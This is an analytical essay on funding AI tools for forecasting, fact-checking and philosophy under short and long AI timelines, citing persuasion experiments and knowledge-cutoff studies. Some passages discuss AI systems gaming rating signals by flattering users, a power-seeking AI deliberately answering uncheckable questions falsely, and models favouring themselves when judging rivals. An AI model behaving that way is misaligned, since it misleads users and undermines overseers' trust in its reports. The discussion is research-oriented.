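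Suppose an AI model that can break into banks' computers will exist in June 2028, and a forecasting service good enough to convince regulators of the danger will be in use that September. Speeding up the service by four months would put it in use a month before the model exists. That might still be too late, because banks would need more than a month to repair their software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that a protective capability has to come early enough for people to build other systems on top of it.

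Nobody knows when the service or the danger will arrive. Suppose the service could arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it, with every gap equally likely. Speeding it up by four months would change which comes first only if the service would otherwise be up to four months late. The chance of that is 4 in 48, or about 8%. If the two are certain to arrive within a year of each other, the chance rises to 4 in 24, or about 17%. These ranges are invented, but they show why the argument appeals to people with short timelines, who expect many important events to fall close together. They also show that most small speed-ups would leave the order unchanged. Funding one is a gamble, but it may still be worth taking if the danger is great enough and AI doesn't advance too fast for any tool to help.

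The gamble gets worse if building the tool also brings the danger forward. 80,000 Hours worries that work on excellent forecasting systems might make AI better at planning, which could help it disempower humans. If the work brought both the tool and the danger forward by four months, they would still arrive in the same order.

Having a tool a few months earlier can also justify work that won't last. Scaffolding, for example, is software that guides an existing AI model through a task, controlling when it searches and when it hands part of the work to another model. The next model may do just as well without scaffolding, but by then the scaffolding may already have helped with a crucial decision. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that it could also help developers produce good training data more quickly.

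Short-lived projects even have an advantage, because their developers have to predict only the next year or so of AI progress. A project meant to be useful in 2032 may depend on methods that nobody uses by then. Forethought's example is machine translation, where deep learning made earlier tools obsolete. Companies may also need a year or two to fill a gap in the market. That delay would hardly matter to someone planning for 2040, but it could use up most of the remaining time for someone who expects the decisive choices before 2029.

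A team can also speed up a useful tool without permission, while delaying a dangerous one often takes broad agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concluded that perhaps 30% of people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) should already be focused on speeding up helpful AI applications, including ones outside epistemics. 80,000 Hours drew heavily on their paper but was more cautious. It wanted perhaps a few hundred people working on decision-making tools, because it was unsure which projects would help and thought some could do harm.

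### Showing leaders what is possible

As AI takes over more of the research, the people who decide how to use computing power will have more say over which applications improve. The head of an AI company could speed up work on forecasting by giving it more chips, without hiring anyone, but someone has to persuade them that this is a good use of the chips.

Early demonstrations of AI forecasting might change what leaders expect, as Finnveden suggested in August 2024. Finnveden called this an indirect strategy, as opposed to improving the tools that leaders will eventually use. This strategy has practical advantages. Developers can easily measure whether a demonstration works. Its methods don't have to work on later models, and the organisation that built it doesn't have to survive competition from AI companies, because the demonstration is no longer needed once leaders' expectations have changed.

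Finnveden was only somewhat enthusiastic, because leaders might pay more attention to how clever AI seems in general than to any special demonstration. Human forecasting was also a discouraging precedent because it had never become widely popular. Finnveden guessed that good forecasting habits help, but not enough to let an outsider beat experienced professionals, and that professions change slowly. AI might catch on more easily, because its developers already score it on all kinds of tasks and its other advantages over human experts should eventually give organisations a strong reason to switch.

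AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which is most of what Finnveden wanted to demonstrate. It is much less clear whether this has had the intended effect on leaders. UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth with 3m* (2025) reports that when the London company Mantic launched its AI forecaster in August 2025, it thought human superforecasting had yet to inform the strategy of major corporations and governments. Showing that superforecasting works had not been enough to get those institutions to use it.

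Finnveden also wanted some of the work to happen inside AI companies, in case outside developers could no longer compete with the companies' models. For governments, he tentatively suggested improving the tools elsewhere first, because working with officials would involve more friction. That was reasonable advice in 2024, but someone who now expects the decisive choices before 2029 has much less time to improve the tools elsewhere first, and the friction could take up much of the time that remains.

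### Selling ordinary forecasts and preparing for a crisis

Todd's 2024 proposal, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, was meant to get around this problem. An organisation would begin by selling AI forecasts on conventional questions, perhaps to financial firms, to gain money, scale and credibility. It would design its product to improve with each new AI model, so that the product would become more helpful as AI sped up. Unlike a company that cared only about profit, it would also prepare for an "AI crunch moment". For example, it could give political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using the tool for other things if they suddenly faced a huge decision about AI regulation.

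The commercial half of this plan has largely happened. FutureSearch, one of the existing projects on Todd's short list, now sells forecasts and says it is beating the stock market. Mantic, co-founded by former Google DeepMind employee Toby Shevlane, raised $4 million before its launch, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). By April 2026, Sooth Labs was raising about $50 million to help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026).

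A charity would therefore probably add little by funding another general forecasting company. Businesses have less reason to give political leaders free access or to improve forecasts that no trader will pay for, so outside money could still make a difference to those parts of Todd's plan. The 2026 proposal *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* would also connect forecasting questions to real decisions and announce the connection in advance. An official who had agreed to consult a forecast before making a decision would find the forecast harder to ignore.

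Todd's plan relies on leaders carrying over their trust from ordinary questions to a crisis, which could go badly wrong. Forethought warns that past cases are least helpful for some of the questions that matter most, and that current models often fail to detect when a question is unfamiliar. AI progress is a prominent example. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

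Alexander's response to an unwelcome forecast shows how hard it is to know when to trust one. He asked two AI forecasting systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen. His movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he set the forecasts aside because he thought this wasn't the kind of question AI forecasters are good at. He admitted that this looked bad. But if governments had believed the forecasts, they might have given up on negotiations that could have succeeded, and the forecasts would then have seemed correct.

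Even a mediocre forecasting tool might do better on average than the intuition and commentators that leaders mostly rely on without one. It could still be worse than no tool, because in a crisis one large mistake can outweigh many small improvements. For example, a minister who is unsure whether an AI system is dangerous may keep a plan for shutting it down, but cancel the plan after reading that the chance of danger is 2%. If several governments use forecasters that run on the same underlying model, they may also all make the same mistake at once, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

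As a remedy, Forethought proposes that developers track and publish where their tools do well and badly. For a crisis over AI, that record would need to cover questions about AI, such as what the next models will be able to do or how a rival government will respond to export rules. Many such questions can be settled within six months, so a team that began now could have hundreds of scored answers before 2029. Officials would still have to decide when to overrule the tool, because a good record on six-month questions is limited evidence of how it would perform in a kind of crisis that has never happened.

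## The case for lasting infrastructure and public epistemic health

Even if a ministry had a forecasting service with a good record on AI questions before 2029, voters, journalists and opposition politicians would still judge the ministry's decisions on whatever information reached them. People who expect the important decisions to be spread over a decade or more put less weight on equipping particular officials, many of whom will have left office by then. They care more about public epistemic health, meaning how well a whole society tells true claims from false ones and rewards honesty.

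Public judgement affects who governs AI and what they can do. Voters choose the politicians who will regulate AI companies, and politicians rarely spend much on a danger that voters don't believe in. If a company convinces most voters that its critics are lying, a minister with excellent forecasts may be unable to act on them.

### Why time favours benefits that compound

Checking claims takes less work as completed checks accumulate. Once somebody has traced a statistic about data centres' water use to its source, anyone who sees it in another article can reuse that work. Readers who find these checks useful may start contributing their own, which attracts more readers.

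An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose a forecasting assistant gives 10 units of benefit a year for three years and then becomes redundant, for a total of 30. A public checking system gives 1 unit in its first year, but its annual benefit grows by 30% a year. Its total after n years is (1.3ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.3, which is 9 after five years, 32 after nine and 167 after fifteen. The system's total passes the assistant's in the ninth year, or in the thirteenth if its annual benefit grows by only 15% a year.

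Compounding is therefore a good reason to choose the public system only if many important decisions are about ten years away or more and the growth lasts that long. The growth might not last, because a system that already reaches most readers can't keep adding them, and one scandal could destroy much of the trust it had built.

Even if timelines are long, there is reason to start building these systems early, because trust and track records take years to develop, although better AI will make the systems themselves cheaper to build later. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden adds that starting early lets people accept a method before they know what it will conclude. On many controversial questions, neither side yet knows which way a careful AI-based investigation would come out, so both might agree that the method is reliable. Once its findings have embarrassed one side, that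 side has a reason to reject it. Some people would no doubt go back on their agreement, but they would have to explain why they had changed their minds.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known case for a slow transition. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, and expect it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, with institutions shaping its course. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and advises policymakers to improve resilience and help AI spread.

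Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, including harm nobody predicted. For example, if people could easily check where a video came from, they would have some protection against fakes from any AI model.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and the important decisions are spread over decades and thousands of institutions, a tool that takes five years to become useful can still help with most of them, while a tool for a few ministers affects only a small share. But slow diffusion would also delay adoption of the tools. If hospitals need twenty years to make full use of AI, newspapers may need as long to adopt provenance tracing.

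*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Someone could accept that objection and still want better public tools, because slow change can also be profound.

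Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) and announced a book for 2027. They found it strange that some readers had recently moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, since they thought a single product shouldn't change anybody's view of where AI is heading. They have also kept examining companies' claims about their products. In May 2026, they and colleagues looked into Google's showcase for its new AI agents (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

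The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in October is harder to dismiss than a single product because it concerns how much AI contributes to a company's work, so it is evidence about adoption as well as ability. However, Anthropic employs AI experts who use their own product, and a court or a regional newspaper would probably change much more slowly.

### How the public systems would work

Forethought published its sketches of tools for "collective epistemics" in December 2025. It thinks developers could build early versions of most of them with existing technology, but some would take longer than others to become useful.

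Users of the social network X already write context notes on misleading posts. X shows a note only if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Suppose 800 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning readers rate two notes. The first note is helpful to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and the second to 65% of the left and 60% of the right. The first would get more helpful votes, 740 to 640, but only the second has broad support on both sides.

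This rule makes it hard for one party to take over the notes, but it doesn't directly test whether a note is true. An accurate note that one side hates may never appear, and a falsehood that both sides like may go uncorrected. Collecting enough ratings from each side also takes time, and by then most of the post's audience may already have seen it.

Forethought proposes extending the notes to the whole internet, with AI writing them. A second AI system would predict whether readers who usually disagree would all find a note helpful, so that the note could appear without waiting for ratings. Readers' ratings would then show whether the prediction was right. Forethought estimates that covering a tweet might cost between $0.01 and $0.10, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

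Getting the notes in front of people would be harder. When *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut, 2026) announced the sketches, one commenter objected that browser extensions almost never become widely used, but then looked up ad blockers and was surprised to find that about 30% of internet users have one. But an ad blocker benefits its user immediately, whereas most people don't go looking for corrections to what they read.

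Forethought's "rhetoric highlighting" would underline misleading sentences as people read. For now, cost is an obstacle. In an hour, a person might read 30 pages of 20 sentences each. If the software consulted an AI model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) each time, the hour would take 3 million tokens. Forethought estimated the cost at a dollar or more, and perhaps hundreds of dollars with some models. Few readers would pay that for everything they read, but a newspaper could check an article once for all its readers.

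A reliability tracker would collect a politician's public statements and compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with what happened, and promises with what the politician did. Users might learn that a minister is accurate about energy but regularly overpromises on housing. Forethought would also have it track who deletes old statements, and who makes interesting ones, so that nobody could earn a perfect record by stating the obvious.

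The tracker needs many predictions to rate a commentator fairly. If a commentator gets 20 of 25 predictions right, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. The tracker would need roughly 150 predictions from each commentator to distinguish one who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. At 30 checkable predictions a year, that would take five years.

AI could shorten the wait by scoring old speeches and columns. Forethought guesses that assessing one person's record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Trust would take longer to build. Politicians with bad ratings would have reason to attack the tracker, sue its owners or set up a friendlier rival, and the tracker would need a long history of visibly fair ratings to survive these attacks.

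Provenance tracing depends even more on scale. Software would split a document into claims, trace each claim's citations back towards the original data, and estimate how reliable each source along the way is. It could also catch circular citations, where two articles are each other's only evidence. A public database would store these assessments for reuse.

If the database covers a random tenth of all documents and a claim depends on a chain of three, the chance that it covers the whole chain is one in a thousand. If it covers 90% of documents, the chance is 73%. Developers could do much better than random by starting with the most cited sources, but the system would still be much less useful when small, so they would get little feedback while making their most important design choices. Forethought suggests starting with parts that are useful alone, such as a button that checks whether a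 cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

Public tests of AI models could be useful much sooner. To test for bias, an evaluator can give a model the same scenario twice and change only which company or party is involved. A model that judges its own developer's misconduct more leniently than a competitor's is biased. To test for flattery, the evaluator can ask for a judgement where one answer would please the user, then change the question so that the opposite answer would please them.

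A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance should occur. One common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. On average, a model scores best by giving its true estimate, so overstating its certainty doesn't help.

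AI companies can train their models to do better on whatever they can measure, so one good test could improve the answers that millions of users receive, even though most people would never look at the results. So even a funder who expects short timelines might want to pay for these tests.

### Honesty as an equilibrium

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people choose to say. It says the tools "could at least conceivably" help establish a high-honesty equilibrium, in which most public statements are honest, people frown on exceptions, and someone usually finds it worthwhile to investigate a suspected lie. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that liars face little penalty, and most people struggle to know whom to trust.

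An invented example shows why either state can last. Suppose a false claim gains a politician 10 units of support. In a mostly honest society, journalists and opponents expose 40% of such claims, and exposure loses the politician 50 units because voters are shocked. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20, which is more than the gain, so politicians have a reason not to lie. In a society where lying is common, fewer people check claims, and voters care less when one is exposed as false. If the chance of exposure is 20% and the loss is 10 units, the expected loss is only 2, so lying gains support on average.

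With these numbers, better checking alone can't turn the second society into the first. Even if the tools exposed every false claim, a politician would gain 10 units from each lie and lose 10, and so break even. Voters would also have to start punishing lies more heavily, and that change of habit could take years.

Forethought thinks the effort could still be well timed, because a society's eventual equilibrium is unusually uncertain while technology is changing how people interact. It argues that a high-honesty society would be better at avoiding catastrophe, since people would find it harder to gain power through manipulation and easier to notice which actions were dangerous. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with corruption, and Forethought gives no example of checking tools moving a society from one equilibrium to the other.

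### Philosophy and other conceptual research

AI for philosophy would probably take the longest to develop because there is no clear signal to train it on. Finnveden's examples of potentially urgent questions include which digital minds deserve moral consideration and when people should settle their views instead of continuing to deliberate.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argues that errors in philosophical method could be permanent. People use their existing methods to judge philosophical conclusions, including conclusions about which methods are good. A civilisation with a flawed method might therefore never discover the flaw, and powerful AI could let it act on its mistakes on an enormous scale. Finnveden similarly worries that someone who had gone down a bad path of deliberation might no longer recognise a better one.

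Suppose governments decide in 2035 that digital minds can't suffer, and companies then create billions of them. If people who held that view had trained the AI advisers that everyone consults, the advisers might dismiss every objection as weak, and no later event would prove them wrong.

The main counter-argument is that this work can wait for better AI. An AI system of the 2030s might do in a week what takes a philosopher a career, which would make much of today's work redundant. Finnveden considers this one of the best arguments against working on such questions now. He replies that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing these problems before it becomes capable of causing them.

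How strong that reply is depends more on takeoff speed than on timelines. In a fast takeoff, AI that can create digital minds might arrive months before AI that can reason well about them, and governments might have to decide how to treat these minds without good advice. In a slow takeoff, people could use each generation of AI to think about the problems the next one raises. A funder who expects AI to arrive late and take off slowly would have time to develop a philosophical assistant, but could also wait until better AI made it much easier to build.

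There is less reason to wait before working out how to tell good philosophical advice from bad, because people will need to know this before they can safely rely on AI for the rest. Finnveden suggests finding ways of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to questions without any. For example, developers could train an AI system to recognise arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Researchers could test now whether its warnings help people answer factual questions correctly. If they do, they might also help with ethics, though nobody can be sure.

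### Does AI persuasion make public tools urgent?

If AI were about to make people much worse at telling true from false, public tools would be urgent whatever the timeline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can do this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a human or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

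AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap. They matched the AI only when it had to write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also only slightly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

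Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, AI had raised donations to a charity more than three times as much as canvassers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to do much lasting harm. The experiments don't show what would happen if people had such conversations every week.

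Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

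Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But their study covers only one policy and eight weeks. A chatbot has few chances to argue about a subject that seldom comes up, so a company might have more influence by slanting answers on topics people ask about every day. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if it lasted until polling day and affected enough voters.

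Evidence from real campaigns also suggests that persuading people is harder outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Too many things affect an election to infer the advertisements' effect from the result, but the low response rate fits Tadepalli's explanation that AI can win arguments but can't make people listen.

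Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

None of this evidence rules out slower damage to public judgement. Finnveden worries that people will ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and that communities will press their members to do the same. This could leave people stuck with false beliefs even if no chatbot tries to persuade them. An experiment that measures opinion on one policy wouldn't detect this kind of damage.

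There is also evidence that AI developers can limit the harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But later corrections reversed the increase, and models were much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to give only accurate information.

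Accurate information can also change beliefs without any attempt to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only provided relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, not detectably less than an AI that tried to persuade. This is encouraging for context notes, although people in an experiment pay more attention than someone scrolling past a note.

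These results are a reason for a funder who wants to protect public judgement to begin with public tests of AI models' honesty. A company could probably correct a misleading model within months of a bad result, while a reliability tracker might need years to earn enough trust to change what politicians say.

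## The case for preparing inputs that AI cannot quickly produce

If AI soon does most research and development, code that people write by hand in 2027 for a forecasting service or a reliability tracker could be easy to replace by 2029. A funder who expects this has a reason to start now on whatever will still be scarce once AI can easily produce software. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, April 2026) makes this case.

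### How the bottleneck moves

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think the main obstacle to better epistemic tools has already changed once. In 2024 it was the quality of AI models, because even a well-designed fact-checker is of little use if its model keeps inventing sources. By 2026 the models were good enough for many tools, and the obstacle was that few people had put serious effort into building those tools.

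Once AI can do the research and development, a company can get more of it done by adding computing power. It could run thousands of copies of a model to design a fact-checker, write its code and decide what to try next. Progress would then depend on how much computing power the company was willing to use, whether people trusted and used the tool, and whether there was ground truth, a reliable signal of whether the tool's answers were right.

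Where no such signal exists, developers can pay experts to judge the answers, but judging becomes a larger share of the work as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a tool takes ten months of programming and two months of expert judging, so judging is a sixth of the work. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, it takes one month, and judging becomes two-thirds of the work. Further speedups in programming can then save at most one more month.

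Even if AI makes human developers several times as productive without fully automating their work, the steps that run at human speed still take up a growing share of the time.

### Tools that drift from the truth

Poor ground truth may prevent developers from building a strong tool. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are more worried that developers will build one anyway, by training it on a signal that only roughly matches the truth. They call the result "epistemic misalignment".

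For example, developers might train an assistant for philosophers on philosophers' ratings of how helpful its answers are. At first, better reasoning would earn better ratings. Later, the easiest way to raise them further might be to sound confident and agree with the user. The ratings would keep going up, so neither developers nor users would notice that the answers had stopped improving.

Developers could use other AI systems as judges, but those judges make mistakes too. If each generation of judges trains the next, adds errors on 2% of questions and corrects half of the errors it inherits, the error rate settles at 4%. If each generation corrects none, the rate reaches 20% after ten generations. The developers couldn't tell which was happening without some questions whose answers they already know.

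A tool can mislead people in this way without having any aims. An AI system that wanted power could do more harm by deliberately giving false answers to the questions that nobody can check.

### How trust gets locked in

Trust lock-in could begin with a mediocre tool that arrives early and, for commercial reasons, promotes itself and disparages its rivals. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think this is more likely than lock-in that begins with a tool built to manipulate its users.

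Web search offers a partial comparison. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on why Google keeps such a large share of searches. Requiring people to choose a search engine barely helped Microsoft's Bing. But Google users who were paid to try Bing thought better of it afterward, and many preferred to keep it. When the researchers changed users' default to Bing, many never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention. The researchers estimate that removing all such barriers to switching would double Bing's share.

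Even then, Google would remain far ahead, so habit explains only part of its lead. Lock-in could be stronger for a fact-checker, because people can usually tell whether a search result is what they wanted but can't easily tell when a fact-check is wrong.

People may also ask an AI tool which AI tools to trust. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude matched their own name or a rival's to words such as "wonderful" and "terrible". On average, the models favoured themselves on 87–98% of the words. A version of GPT-4o that hadn't been told which model it was showed no such preference, but it preferred Gemini when the researchers told it that it was Gemini. Similar biases appeared when models assessed job candidates and AI technologies.

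The researchers tested 2025 models, and matching words is a very different task from recommending a fact-checker. But telling Gemini to be unbiased made no difference, so a developer's instruction to be fair may not be enough. An auditor could change the name a model goes by, as the researchers did, and check whether its recommendations change.

A bad tool can also make its own flaws harder to notice, as a flawed philosophical method can. According to Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), there is some self-correction, but also a real chance that a society's reasoning gets stuck at a very good or very bad level.

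### Choosing work that lasts

In Forethought's August 2024 essay, Finnveden had already drawn two tests from the two reasons why work on epistemic tools stops mattering. Because of the bitter lesson, the work should gain from extra computing power, and because of competition from AI companies, it should be something they won't do better anyway.

Automatic question-writing passes the first test. One AI system writes questions about tomorrow's news, another forecasts the answers, and a third reads the next day's newspaper and scores them. More computing power lets them produce more questions to train on. General improvements, such as making AI better at long tasks, fail the second test. Finnveden mainly worried that 2024 models might not be quite good enough to make automatic question-writing easy.

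In 2025, Forethought's appendices on tools for existential security added other ways an investment could be wasted. A charity's money might replace money that a company would have spent, or automation might later make the same work trivially easy. The appendices therefore recommend work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input or experiments on living things. They also recommend good datasets over scaffolding for one particular model, because a dataset is more likely to be useful for the next model.

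The 2026 essay applies this reasoning to the period when AI does most of the development. It suggests, among other things, collecting data that only accumulates at human speed. Somebody could gather many people's judgements about what wise decisions look like, or record the discussions of a research team whose work they hope to automate. Those discussions have to be recorded as they happen, because no amount of AI labour could record them afterwards.

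Experiments on people are urgent for a similar reason. Finnveden wanted to find out which arguments and kinds of AI help lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. One way is to have people forecast events with an AI adviser and check their accuracy. In 2029, a developer could train an AI system only on text written before 2027 and ask it to forecast that year's events, but people would already know what happened, so they have to make their forecasts beforehand.

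Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also suggest designing training loops in which AI improves by competing against itself. Chess programs can learn this way because the rules determine who has won. The hard part would be finding a similar contest for arguments, in which the better argument wins and not just the more persuasive one. The search is worth starting now because models may become able to learn a great deal from the right loop before they can invent it.

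They also want AI companies, large charitable funders and governments to care about epistemic tools before automated development arrives, and to learn which ones are worth having. They suggest that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building their own. They also think tools should leave a record outsiders can inspect, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

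### Forecasting, misinformation and philosophy compared

What to prepare depends on what a tool will be short of. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden work through three cases.

| | Forecasting | Misinformation tracking | Conceptual research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Good, except for very long-range questions | Available for some claims, disputed for others | Very poor |
| Main danger | Less serious than in the other two cases | Trust lock-in | Undetected drift from the truth |
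| What to do first | Prepare data with strict date cut-offs | Start early and openly | Study how to evaluate answers |

Forecasting has enough ground truth and commercial interest, and tools with a good record should attract users. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore think the most useful preparation might be data for building models with strict knowledge cut-offs, which are trained on nothing written after a certain date. Developers would normally have to wait five years to learn which methods work for five-year forecasts. With a model whose training data ends in 2015, they could test those methods today on the events of 2020.

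Asking an ordinary model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the advantage the models had on questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. On questions about late 2024, a DeepSeek model whose training data covered most of that period had an average error score of 0.136, where lower is better. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither had seen. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned anything from after the cut-off, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

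Developers also cannot rely on the cut-off dates that AI companies announce. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date.

Building a model with a real knowledge cut-off is slow. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into the model, probably because some of the texts had wrong dates or modern introductions. Older software for transcribing scanned pages makes so many errors that training on its output is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

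For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their texts, but still found it hard to eliminate every leak of later text. Their model got 43% on a test of easy science questions, while a smaller modern model got 77%.

Models this weak can't show which methods would help the best forecasters of 2026. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far behind those forecasters. It is easier to find enough text for more recent cut-offs. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, but each has only 1.3 billion parameters. A funder might therefore do better to pay for large, carefully dated archives, which developers could use to train much stronger models once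 computing power is cheaper.

Finnveden adds that the archive needn't be perfect. If somebody mistakes an old article for a new one, the model just has slightly less to read, but the opposite mistake can give away the answer.

Finnveden expected there to be too little data to train directly on forecasts more than a year ahead. He suggested using forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of reasoning work. People would have to understand the lessons to judge whether they apply to longer forecasts. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly" might also hold for a ten-year forecast, but nobody could tell whether an incomprehensible 100,000-word prompt would still work.

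A widely trusted misinformation tracker has enormous influence. Building one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of than propagandists do. Once it mostly takes computing power, propagandists will be able to buy what they need as easily as charities can. Responsible developers therefore have a reason to win users before that happens.

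Accuracy alone may not be enough to decide which tool deserves trust, because experts disagree too. In a study by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts from X and agreed with each other only 59% of the time.

People are already getting into the habit of asking AI to check facts. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to two AI systems on X between February and September 2025. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Wack and Warren studied a sample of posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that carried one of X's public context notes. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, so most gave readers no easy way to check them.

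Openness let Wack and Warren find a problem with X's context notes. X publishes every note, its ratings and the rules for displaying it, so they could see that contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, and that X's rules kept it from showing any of them. This matters because, where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged about half of the posts to be true. Openness hasn't fixed the problem, though. X has said it plans to change the rule, but the rule still applied in October 2026.

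AI could write the notes while people continued to judge them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an open system for this and cites an analysis in which AI writers had a larger share of their notes rated helpful than human writers did. Such a system would use cheap AI labour without letting one company's model determine what readers see.

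Undetected drift is the greatest concern in conceptual research, because people are bad at telling whether an explanation has made something clearer or just feels satisfying. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also worry that people will adopt philosophical assistants too readily, before anyone can tell whether they help. This is another reason to study evaluation first.

We don't yet know how well AI can evaluate research. A pilot in *Grant Proposal*, a plan for testing this, compared GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings of 55 papers with human ratings. The correlation was about 0.4–0.6, depending on what the evaluators were rating. *Grant Proposal* calls these results preliminary. Even a firm figure would be hard to interpret, because a correlation can't show whether the AI's ratings differ because it made mistakes or because it noticed things that the humans missed.

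One commenter on *The good, the bad and the ugly* thinks AI is already speeding up mathematics and coding, where feedback is easy to get, while doing little for philosophy or long-term strategy. The commenter couldn't give AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its verdict on the paper's conclusions.

A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that only an understanding of what philosophy is and how it works could justify high confidence that the danger had passed. One of the essay's authors replied that they had the more modest aim of improving the odds with several measures, none of them decisive. The author also doubted that this understanding would be enough, since people might not care about doing philosophy well. The commenter answered that people might care more once they understood it, as had happened with mathematics and science. Neither offered a way to reach high confidence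 soon, so the case for studying evaluation is that it should reduce the risk, by an unknown amount.

### Why a fast takeoff can favour slow work

Expecting a fast takeoff can lead someone to prioritize what takes longer to prepare, whereas someone who thinks only about short timelines will usually prefer whatever can be ready soonest.

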